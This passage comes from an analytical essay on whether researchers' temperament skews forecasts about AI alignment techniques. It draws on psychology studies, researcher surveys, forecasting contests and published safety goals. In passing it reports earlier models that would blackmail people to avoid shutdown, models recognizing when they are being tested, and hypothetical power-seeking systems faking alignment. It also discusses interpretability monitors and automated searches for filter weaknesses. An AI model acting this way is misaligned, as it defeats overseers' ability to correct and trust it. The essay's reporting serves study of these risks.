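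Wanting to finish quickly has a similar effect. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people who could win money by being among the fastest to fold an origami figure predicted shorter times than people offered no reward, but took about as long. The effect may depend on temperament. Halkjelsvik and colleagues found in two experiments that when people had a reason to be quick, those with a strong desire for control made more optimistic predictions than those with a weaker one. This happened even when participants were only predicting how long a bowl would take to fill with tap water and had no influence over the time.

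If alignment researchers are similar, the trait that predicts forecasting errors might be a desire for control rather than optimism, and it might matter only when researchers face a deadline or compete for a prize for being first. A questionnaire study of researchers under no time pressure could then find no effect, even if temperament matters a good deal in the months before a product launch.

### When apparent optimism comes from the answer scale

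Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that some of the best-known evidence for unrealistic optimism could be a statistical artifact. Imagine a hundred people, five of whom will get a certain disease, and suppose that everyone somehow knows which group they are in. The average risk is 5%. A researcher asks them to compare their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 95 people who won't get the disease correctly answer −1, for slightly lower. The five who will get it correctly answer +3. The average answer is

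(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8

Nobody in the group has made a mistake, but the researcher concludes that people are too optimistic because the group as a whole seems to believe that its risk is below average, which is impossible. The answers could average zero only if the five people answered +19, but the scale stops at +3.

*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) replies that such criticisms mainly concern studies that average how members of a group compare themselves with other people, and that even there they are less damaging than they seem. Forecasts that researchers check against results don't have this problem. The clinical investigators, for example, weren't comparing their trials with an average and could have given any answer from 0% to 100%.

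The objection does limit what a survey of safety researchers could show. If most of them said their own technique was more promising than average, that wouldn't prove they were too optimistic. A few hopeless techniques could drag the average down, so that most techniques really are above it.

### Whether pessimists judge more accurately

The best-known evidence for the idea that pessimists see the world accurately comes from an experiment that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. In each of 40 rounds, students had three seconds to press a button or leave it alone, and then a light either came on or didn't. After the last round, they estimated how much control they had over the light. In one version they had none, but when the light came on often, the typical student still claimed about 40% control, according to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen. Only the depressed students were reasonably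 accurate.

Psychologists called this *depressive realism*, and the idea became popular. But when other researchers combined all the relevant studies, they found only a very small effect, and a later attempt to replicate the original finding failed. *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* adds that depressive realism doesn't seem to extend to predictions of random future events or to judgments about other people's circumstances. So there is little reason to think that a depressed researcher would be better at predicting whether a colleague's technique will work.

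Realism is also hard to distinguish from a habit of giving low answers. Someone who always denies having any control will be exactly right when the button does nothing and badly wrong when it works. The pessimists who gave every technique a 40% chance pose the same problem, and the solution is again to test people in both kinds of situation.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe experiments that suggest surroundings can affect how optimistically starlings choose. The birds learned to press one lever after a two-second light to get food immediately, and another after a 15-second light to get it later. When the light lasted somewhere in between, birds in comfortable cages, with baths and natural branches, more often chose the lever for immediate food. Birds in small, boring cages judged the lights more accurately and got more food as a result. It would be hard to justify applying this result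 to human researchers, but it does show that an optimistic or pessimistic pattern of choices needn't come from a fixed temperament.

The 25 students in Oslo became less optimistic over a few months. Early in the semester, 16 of them expected an A or a B. Just before the exam, ten did, and a few days after it, when they could no longer affect the result, only five did. Nine students actually got an A or a B. The group had gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic, though their temperaments presumably changed little. Jørgensen and Faugli suggest that optimism may help students work hard early on and pessimism may later protect them from disappointment, but the students may also just have learned more about how they were doing. A safety researcher's estimate might similarly depend on whether they make it at the start of a project or the day before the results are due.

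People who aren't pessimists by temperament can also have practical reasons to give pessimistic estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say that restaurant staff tend to exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers get angry if they wait longer than promised. An engineer who would be blamed if a safety technique failed may be cautious for the same reason.

Some people expect the worst as a way of preparing for it, which psychologists call *defensive pessimism*. A student with excellent grades may insist before each exam that it will go badly, think through what could go wrong, and study accordingly. Suppose she always gives herself a 50% chance of passing and passes nine exams out of ten. Her average Brier score is 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing about her and always guesses 50%. Saying 90% each time would have improved it to 0.09. But the low forecasts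 may be part of how she gets herself to study, and if so, scoring them as sincere predictions misses their purpose.

A researcher with this habit might give a deception-detection tool a 10% chance of working and list a dozen ways it could fail. The 10% may be far too low, but the list could still be the best guide to what the team should test next. The number itself is a poor correction for optimism. The thesis students studied by Buehler and colleagues took longer, on average, than even their worst-case forecasts.

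## Temperament and expectations among safety researchers

No study seems to have both measured safety researchers' temperaments and checked their forecasts about techniques against the outcomes. The closest is a survey that AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran in early 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers answered questions about their personalities and the state of their field. The survey is relevant to premise 3, that safety researchers differ in temperament and that this shapes their readiness judgments.

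AE Studio recruited almost all its survey respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, and gave $40 to a safety organization for each eligible response. When a reader of the post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, asked who counted as an alignment researcher, the company encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part. Respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as at small nonprofits and training programs. Most were under 30, and about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

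It is hard to know how well these volunteers represent the field. AE Studio used much the same method to recruit about 250 members of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), who rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone who works on larger surveys of the movement reported the opposite among more than 500 employees of its organizations. AE Studio replied that the surveys had asked different questions. That may explain the difference, but the recruitment method could also have produced an unusual sample.

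### Anxious researchers and optimistic leaders

The survey included questionnaires on the *Big Five* personality traits, moral values, risk-taking and self-control. The alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on four of the five traits. The largest difference was in *neuroticism*, a tendency toward stress and negative emotions. Berg and colleagues took the general-population scores from an earlier paper, so the two groups may have differed in more than their work. For example, men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the alignment researchers.

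Neuroticism isn't the same as pessimism. Someone can lie awake worrying about a deception tool and still give it an 80% chance of working.

The survey measured trait optimism with separate items, such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist." These aren't the LOT-R, so we can't compare the answers with those of the adults in Leipzig. Berg and colleagues found a group of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organizations. This group may be very small, since about 18% of respondents (about 22 people) said they led or helped to lead an organization.

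Leaders' optimism could be influential because leaders apply for grants and talk to officials. Berg and colleagues think that optimism motivates good leaders. Perhaps only an optimist would think it worthwhile to start an organization, or perhaps people become more cheerful when their organization survives. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it asked people only once. It also asked about life in general, so it doesn't show that the leaders were more hopeful about alignment.

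### What researchers expected, and what they thought others expected

Respondents rated their agreement with statements about alignment and then predicted how the community as a whole would answer. They generally disagreed that research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Yet they were more hopeful about significant progress by then than they expected the community to be.

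These findings are compatible because solving alignment is a much higher standard than making significant progress. But quoting only one of them can make the same 125 people sound pessimistic or optimistic.

If researchers overestimate their colleagues' pessimism, a hopeful researcher who lowers an estimate to fit in with the field will lower it too far. But respondents predicted the views of the whole community, and Berg and colleagues checked these predictions against respondents' own views. If hopeful people were more likely to volunteer for the survey, the predictions could have been right.

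The respondents correctly predicted that the most popular research directions would be testing models and *interpretability*, which means working out what happens inside a model. But they expected their colleagues to think that AGI was less than five years away, and most of the colleagues who answered didn't.

Berg and colleagues use the finding that alignment isn't on track to argue for neglected approaches, which their company pursues. They disclose this interest, and it doesn't make the answers wrong.

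### Newer surveys

Researchers' views may have changed a lot since early 2024. Two surveys from 2026 are more recent, but neither measured temperament.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behavior of recent models, while others thought the models were still misaligned in a way that would be disastrous if they became more capable.

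Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. With 59 people, that is borderline statistically significant. Temperament might explain some of the remaining variation, and so might the wording of the question, since attendees had different ideas of what disempowerment means. One commenter objected that the organizers had chosen people partly for their similar views and then given them reading that supported those views. The organizers agreed that this had an effect but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested.

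CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes a poll by an organization that wants AI systems to be compassionate. The poll covered tools similar to the deception detector, but not whether alignment as a whole was on track. Among voters on a public forum, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. A separate panel of 14 researchers was more evenly split. One panelist thought AIs would be able to do this only if developers put strong training pressure on them or gave them a lot of influence over training. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people imagining different situations rather than from optimism or pessimism. The panel was also unusual because many of its members work on animal welfare or on the risk that AI could cause suffering on a vast scale.

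### Whether personality predicts researchers' views

Personality seems to be related to how the general public feels about AI. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that less neurotic and less lonely Americans tended to view AI more favorably. But safety researchers have much more technical evidence, so personality could affect their views less.

Berg and colleagues found that personality scores predicted alignment researchers' positions better than chance. They used a *random forest*, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether a person's score on a trait is above 3. How much people valued liberty was the most useful score for predicting who supported a pause in AI development, while self-control was the most useful for predicting how promising they found methods of controlling AI.

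This is some evidence that researchers' personalities are related to their views, but not that their optimism is related to them. The program used many traits at once, and trait optimism wasn't the most useful in either example. The program could have beaten chance even if optimists and pessimists had given the same answers.

Testing many traits against many opinions also produces coincidences. Berg and colleagues report that people who were less willing to wait for rewards tended to be keener on theoretical alignment work. The correlation was 0.19, and one at least that strong would occur about 3% of the time if the two were unrelated. But about five in every 100 unrelated pairs will pass the usual 5% threshold. Berg and colleagues call their project exploratory and recommend follow-up studies.

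The program also predicted opinions rather than errors. Supporting a pause is a policy preference, so it has no error to measure, and the survey has no outcome to compare with the belief that alignment is on track.

The *alignment survey dashboard* includes the anonymized answers, so anyone could easily check whether the more optimistic respondents were more likely to think that alignment was on track. Nobody seems to have published that analysis. If it found nothing, the result would be hard to interpret, because the true correlation might be only about 0.20, as in the earlier example of a single forecast, and a survey of 125 people has only about a 60% chance of detecting one that small.

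Another approach is to check whether people who are gloomy about one question are also gloomy about others, as we would expect if a general outlook influenced them all. AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* describes spot checks on a survey of machine learning researchers, in which several random pairs of questions about bad outcomes didn't look correlated. But temperament could have a real effect without showing up in such a check. With the standard deviations from the same example (5 points for outlook and 20 for everything else), the correlation between two forecasts by the same people would be

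5² / (5² + 20²) ≈ 0.06

which is far too small to notice by eye. The people in that survey also weren't safety researchers.

### What experts know and believe

Experts may disagree because they have read different things or think of AI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

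Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and we could just turn off an AI that behaved badly. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The second group also knew more about safety research. For example, 15% of people familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than humans) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

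Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it could also be that people who are already worried read more about safety. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, one of which didn't mention catastrophic risk, and none of the passages changed their views much. A short passage is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but this result doesn't support the idea that information changes people's minds.

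The survey shows very little about differences among safety researchers, who made up 9.3% of the respondents. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.57 (11/7) and 4.71 (33/7), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the study. Field also didn't measure personality, so we can't tell whether gloomier people are more likely to see AI as an uncontrollable agent.

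### Nine failed predictions in a puzzle game

*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* gives an anecdote in which alignment researchers did make checkable forecasts, in an exercise with the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally experiment until they find a solution, but the researchers had to plan the whole solution in advance and say how likely it was to work.

Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they picked another assumption and again gave it about 70%. They made nine predictions, one of which may have been 60%, and all nine were wrong.

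The nine forecasts weren't independent, because each person was stuck on a single level. If they had been independent forecasts of 70% by well-calibrated people, the chance of nine failures would be 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Counting only each person's first attempt gives 0.3³, or about 1 in 37. People are also more likely to write about an exercise when its results are striking. Nobody measured the three researchers' temperaments, so it is unclear whether optimists would have done worse than others.

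Because the game's designers made every level solvable, the researchers who played it were right that some unlikely-looking assumption had to be true. But they were too confident in the first one they thought of. There might be five assumptions that would each make a level solvable, only one of which is true. If none looks more likely than the rest, each deserves a probability of 20%. The same reasoning is even riskier in alignment, where nobody has guaranteed that there is a solution.

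A later group included more experienced people, several of whom leaned pessimistic, and the organizer thought it did better overall. One person solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. The better results could be due to pessimism, but they could just as easily be due to experience.

### Hopeful and doubtful researchers in their own words

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) of being more optimistic about alignment than ever before. The main evidence is a test in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behavior from a model and another judges the result. Anthropic's models from November 2025 did much better on it than those from May. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and fairly simple training reduced this kind of behavior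 to almost nothing.

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, is more doubtful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but argues that researchers haven't yet met the hard parts of the problem. People can still read what a model has done and see whether it was bad, but they won't be able to do that reliably with systems much smarter than they are. Hubinger is most worried about training AI systems to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company. Such training could reward seeking power, and a system that learned to seek power might pretend to be aligned. Two years earlier, Hubinger had put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. Developers had done little such training since, so there was little new evidence.

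Leike accepts that nobody knows how to align superhuman systems. He and Hubinger disagree mainly about whether researchers need to solve that problem themselves. Leike thinks they only need to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they will be able to check its work because it is in their own field. Hubinger also supports this plan, but warns that making such a system trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first, and that there may not be enough time. They mostly agree about the test results, but disagree about whether those results will carry over to more capable systems and how much time there is.

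*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, takes a position between the two. Barak thinks that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. He finds it encouraging that they show little sign of scheming, because developers can then use some models to monitor others. But he doesn't think alignment is good enough to let AI take over the research.

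Several researchers have changed their minds much faster than temperament usually changes. Leike was nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about the risks, which "didn't age well". Hubinger once put the chance of catastrophe from the first stage of training alone at 5–10% and now puts it at 1–5%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026.

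New evidence is a more plausible cause of these changes than temperament, although the mood among colleagues may have contributed. Temperament could still explain a lasting gap between two researchers' estimates. If one gives a technique a 30% chance of working and the other gives it 50%, and good news raises both estimates by 20 points, they will still be 20 points apart.

People who become hopeful may also leave the field. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. If others do the same, the researchers who remain will be more worried on average.

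### Why explaining a view doesn't refute it

Optimists and pessimists about AI sometimes use psychology to explain each other's views. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers" and points to incentives for making gloomy predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist, complains that people find comforting reasons to believe their questionable assumptions, according to the post about the puzzle game. The post adds that some people dismiss him as too negative.

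These explanations may be accurate, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. If an anxious researcher tries to break the deception tool and finds a type of lie that it always misses, anxiety explains why the researcher looked, but the tool still misses the lie. To refute Hubinger, a critic would have to show that people can oversee systems smarter than themselves or that training for long-term goals is safe, and Hubinger's temperament is irrelevant to both questions.

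Temperament matters when we have only someone's opinion and can't check the reasons for it. Suppose a funder thinks a technique has a 50% chance of working and asks one of three researchers about it. The researchers differ in how often they praise techniques that turn out to work and how often they praise ones that turn out to fail.

| Researcher | Praises techniques that work | Praises techniques that fail | Chance it works after praise | Chance it works after criticism |
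|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Optimist | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Pessimist | 15% | 5% | 75% | 47% |

For example, the optimist's praise raises the chance to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. The funder learns little from it because the optimist praises nearly everything, but it is still very slight evidence of success, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason to expect failure. The pessimist's criticism lowers the chance only to 47%.

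The funder learns much more when the optimist or the pessimist says something out of character. Criticism from the optimist lowers the chance from 50% to 25%, and praise from the pessimist raises it from 50% to 75%, as much as praise from the good judge does.

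## How forecasts about alignment techniques have turned out

The funder in that example knew how often each researcher praised techniques that turned out to work. Real funders seldom know this, because alignment researchers rarely publish a probability and a date for a technique and then report what happened. They mostly publish goals with target dates, along with claims that they sometimes soften or withdraw later.

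We can measure calibration only when people give probabilities. A company that aims to finish a tool by January hasn't said how likely it thinks this is, and it may have chosen a hard target to push its staff. Revised claims are even harder to use because reversals attract more attention than steady progress, and few researchers write a post to say that a technique is doing about as well as they expected.

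### One safety measure in a forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to predict AI progress. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would achieve on four *benchmarks*, or standard tests, by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three measured ability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (recognizing what happens in short videos). The fourth, based on a set of small pictures called CIFAR-10, measured *robustness*, or how often a system still recognizes a picture after someone has altered it slightly to fool the system.

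| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

AI systems beat the forecasts on all three tests of ability and fell short on robustness. The MATH and MMLU scores were above the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The robustness score was within its interval, so that forecast was a little high but not clearly wrong.

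These results fit the idea that people overestimate progress on safety and underestimate progress on everything else, but one robustness score is weak evidence for it. Recognizing altered pictures is also only loosely related to alignment, since a system could recognize every one of them and still deceive its users. The predictions came from professional forecasters rather than safety researchers, and none of the forecasters were predicting the success of their own techniques.

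They may not have tried very hard either, because the average payout was about $20 per question. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then, and AI systems reached that score in 2022.

The 12.7% forecast for MATH was too low only because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier.

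Robustness did reach the forecast level, but late. In February 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues reported 70.7% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, about seven months after the date for which the forecasters had predicted 70.4%. On MATH, the forecasters in 2021 had expected 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025, but the best score by June 2023 was already 69.6%. Hypermind's forecasters had updated their predictions by then, and their new range for MATH contained the result, but their new range for MMLU was again much too low.

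In 2021, Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. He did much better in July 2022, when he published his own distributions for the following June. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle of what he expected. Other AI experts who made formal predictions that year also did fairly well. Steinhardt thought this was partly because they had put more effort into these predictions than into the casual remarks he had heard before, and partly because experts who agree to register a forecast may be better at forecasting. Steinhardt works on AI safety, so this is a rare example of a safety researcher with a published, checkable record. But it covers only two forecasts, both about what AI can do rather than about alignment techniques.

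### Underestimating AI can make safety work late

Forecasts of AI's abilities matter for readiness because a technique has to work before people depend on the systems it is meant for. Suppose our researcher correctly predicts that the deception tool will take two years, but expects the models that need it to arrive in three. If they arrive in one, the tool will be a year late. Underestimating how soon AI will gain new abilities can therefore make someone too optimistic about safety.

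The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on a test of machine learning research. They were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Their largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion by the end of the year and which was $30.4 billion.

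Most of these forecasters were worried about AI, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. This comparison is not quite a test of temperament, since people can expect fast progress for technical reasons.

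Three of the questions in the survey asked for probabilities and had a clear outcome. They concerned whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its own models in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in acting autonomously. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. The average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

This is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, though three related questions are far too few to judge anyone.

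Superforecasters have underestimated AI too. In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts predicted MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. At first the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55%, but it had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. They hadn't foreseen Minerva, which scored 50.3% in 2022. Both groups' final forecasts were lower than the typical forecast in August 2023 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where forecasters had another year of evidence. Steinhardt judged that the experts had done better than the superforecasters, perhaps only because they heard about Minerva in time, but that the experts may still have been too sure of their ranges.

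Safety researchers who underestimate AI progress, as many people do, will think they have more time than they really have, but those who expected fast progress all along won't, even if they are very hopeful about their own technique.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried to build a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting hurt. It trained a *classifier*, a program that sorts things into categories, to recognize and block passages involving injury. It used *adversarial training*, in which developers train a system on examples designed to make it fail. Fictional injuries were a convenient stand-in for real catastrophes, which are also hard to define precisely and which a safe system must avoid almost without exception.

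Redwood wanted a system in which no one could find a failure. It thought that success would be the first demonstration of a modern AI system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. In 2022 it reported that it had fallen well short. Adversarial training hadn't made the system's mistakes on ordinary text less common, and the system still let through some graphic descriptions of injuries.

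Redwood then said its first post about the project had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. It added a note saying so to the original post.

Redwood hadn't published a probability of success, so we can't tell whether it expected to reach its goal or thought of it as a long shot. The clearer mistake came later, when the team described its results too favorably. Of the three claims in a readiness estimate, the one about the team's own test should be the easiest to get right, and that was the one it overstated. Optimism is one possible explanation, and another is that people naturally want to present a young organization's first big project well.

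Concluding from Redwood's poor result that adversarial training doesn't work would be too pessimistic. Redwood said it hadn't shown that, because its own choices during training might explain the result. The classifier was a small model, and it could fail by not recognizing that a passage described an injury. A more capable model would probably make that mistake less often, though it might fail for other reasons. Redwood remained enthusiastic about the approach and moved on to simpler tasks where it could learn faster.

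Redwood is also easy to single out because it publicly corrected its claims. Other teams may have made equally inflated claims and never corrected them. If so, a list of public corrections would mostly identify the more honest researchers.

### Hopes for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have published more goals and revisions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that researchers would be able to do something like a brain scan of an advanced model within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive before then.

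The bet is closer to a forecast than the goal is, because Amodei says how confident he is, though only in words. Neither date has arrived. The bet runs until at least 2030, and the goal's "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. It is also unclear how many problems count as "most", or how often a method has to catch one to be reliable. Without an agreed standard, Anthropic and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the goal had been met.

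In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. Another is that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so people can't catch every problem by reading what they write.

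The team has also found it difficult to fully explain how a model works. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. But Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to reach Amodei's goal by the start of 2027, though it could still do so by the end of that year. The new priorities may help, since detecting a problem doesn't require understanding everything else about the model.

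Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction earlier, after disappointing results with *sparse autoencoders*, programs meant to separate a model's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. Many researchers had put their hopes in them for several years. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests from users than a much simpler method trained directly on the model's internal activity. The gap was especially large on kinds of request the methods hadn't been trained on. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December it had largely replaced "ambitious reverse-engineering" with work on specific safety problems where it could measure progress, as Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

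Neel Nanda, who leads that team, had once hoped for much more. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that interpretability could be useful alongside other safeguards but was unlikely to be reliable enough on its own. Later that year he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field he had dreamed of was probably dead. He was still hopeful about more modest uses. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said he had been influenced by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognized when researchers were testing it, and Anthropic used interpretability to help study how much this affected its behavior.

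None of these changes is a missed deadline. DeepMind's team hadn't promised that sparse autoencoders would beat simpler methods by a certain date, and it may have been right to try them. If a method has a 20% chance of working and would be extremely valuable if it did, a sensible researcher might well spend two years on it. Four out of five such projects would fail even if every forecast were perfectly calibrated. But a researcher who was too attached to the method might have kept going for longer.

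Some researchers have become more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes that the outlook for interpretability may be "far better" than he had feared. Researchers had found that some neurons, the simple units that make up a model, seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, concluded that models pack unrelated ideas together so tightly that people would first have to untangle them, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

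Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading. Researchers could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. He reports that after design changes that developers now make routinely, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to understand, with the same model size and training data. If he is right and the finding carries over, an overly pessimistic belief led much of the field to adopt a harder method than it needed.

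Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his employer would benefit if it were true. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a generally favorable reply by the LessWrong user testingthewaters, points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. Researchers who understand what a neuron does are also still some way from being able to detect when a model is lying.

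These revisions are hard to explain by temperament. Nanda went from high hopes to modest ones, while Cammarata went from doubt to high hopes. Both say research results changed their minds.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people, within four years. It planned to do this mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research, and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed, but it was optimistic.

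The project's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety.

The plan ended after about ten months, but its four-year deadline isn't until July 2027. Someone else might still solve the problem by then. In that case, OpenAI would have been right about the timing, even though another group did the work. If nobody solves it, it won't be clear whether the original team could have succeeded with the time and computing power it was promised.

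Forecasters who take the inside view tend to leave out events like the leaders' departure. With an outside view, they would have asked how often four-year projects at fast-growing companies keep their leaders, budget and purpose. The answer might have discouraged even a forecaster who was right about the science.

### Anthropic's dated goals

The most detailed public record of safety goals comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company described the goals as "ambitious but achievable" and said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed, changed or retired, includes their original wording and often records how confident the company was.

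| Goal | Date set (2026) | Original target | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate the search for weaknesses in safeguards | February 19 | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution | February 19 | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly achieved, retired October 19, 2026 |
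| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | February 19 | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed March 29, 2026 |
| Choose and start one to three bold security projects | February 19 | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed by April 2, 2026 |
| Publish policy proposals | February 19 | July 1, 2026 | None given | Completed by July 8, 2026 |
| Work out what extreme security would require | April 2 | May 15, 2026 | None given | Target moved to September 30, "broadly achieved" |
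| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | April 2 | September 30, 2026 | None given | Completed September 30, 2026 |

According to Anthropic, five more goals were open on October 19, 2026, with target dates between December 15, 2026 and July 1, 2027. They include a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and complete records of the company's important AI development work, both due on January 1, 2027.

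Most of the finished goals are weak evidence of how well people can forecast research. A company can almost guarantee that it will write an internal report within six weeks, so its high confidence was easy to justify. But automating the search for weaknesses was a real research problem, and Anthropic warned at the start that progress might be hard to predict.

Anthropic uses filters to stop people from getting its models to help with chemical or biological weapons, and it pays outsiders to report ways around them. The company wanted an automated system that would find weaknesses at least as well as all those outsiders together. In October 2026 it reported 24 comparisons between the two, covering eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

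The project took 229 of the 316 days allowed, finishing almost three months early. This is the clearest case here of safety research beating a published expectation, judged by a standard that Anthropic set in advance. It doesn't show that the people involved were too pessimistic, since they may have privately expected to finish even sooner, like the students who beat their deadlines but finished later than they had predicted. The forecast was also given with "moderate confidence" rather than a probability, so its Brier score would be 0.16 if that meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%.

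The result is also a little narrower than the goal as originally worded, which covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons. The reported comparison covers only the filters for biological weapons. Finding weaknesses quickly is useful only if the company can fix them.

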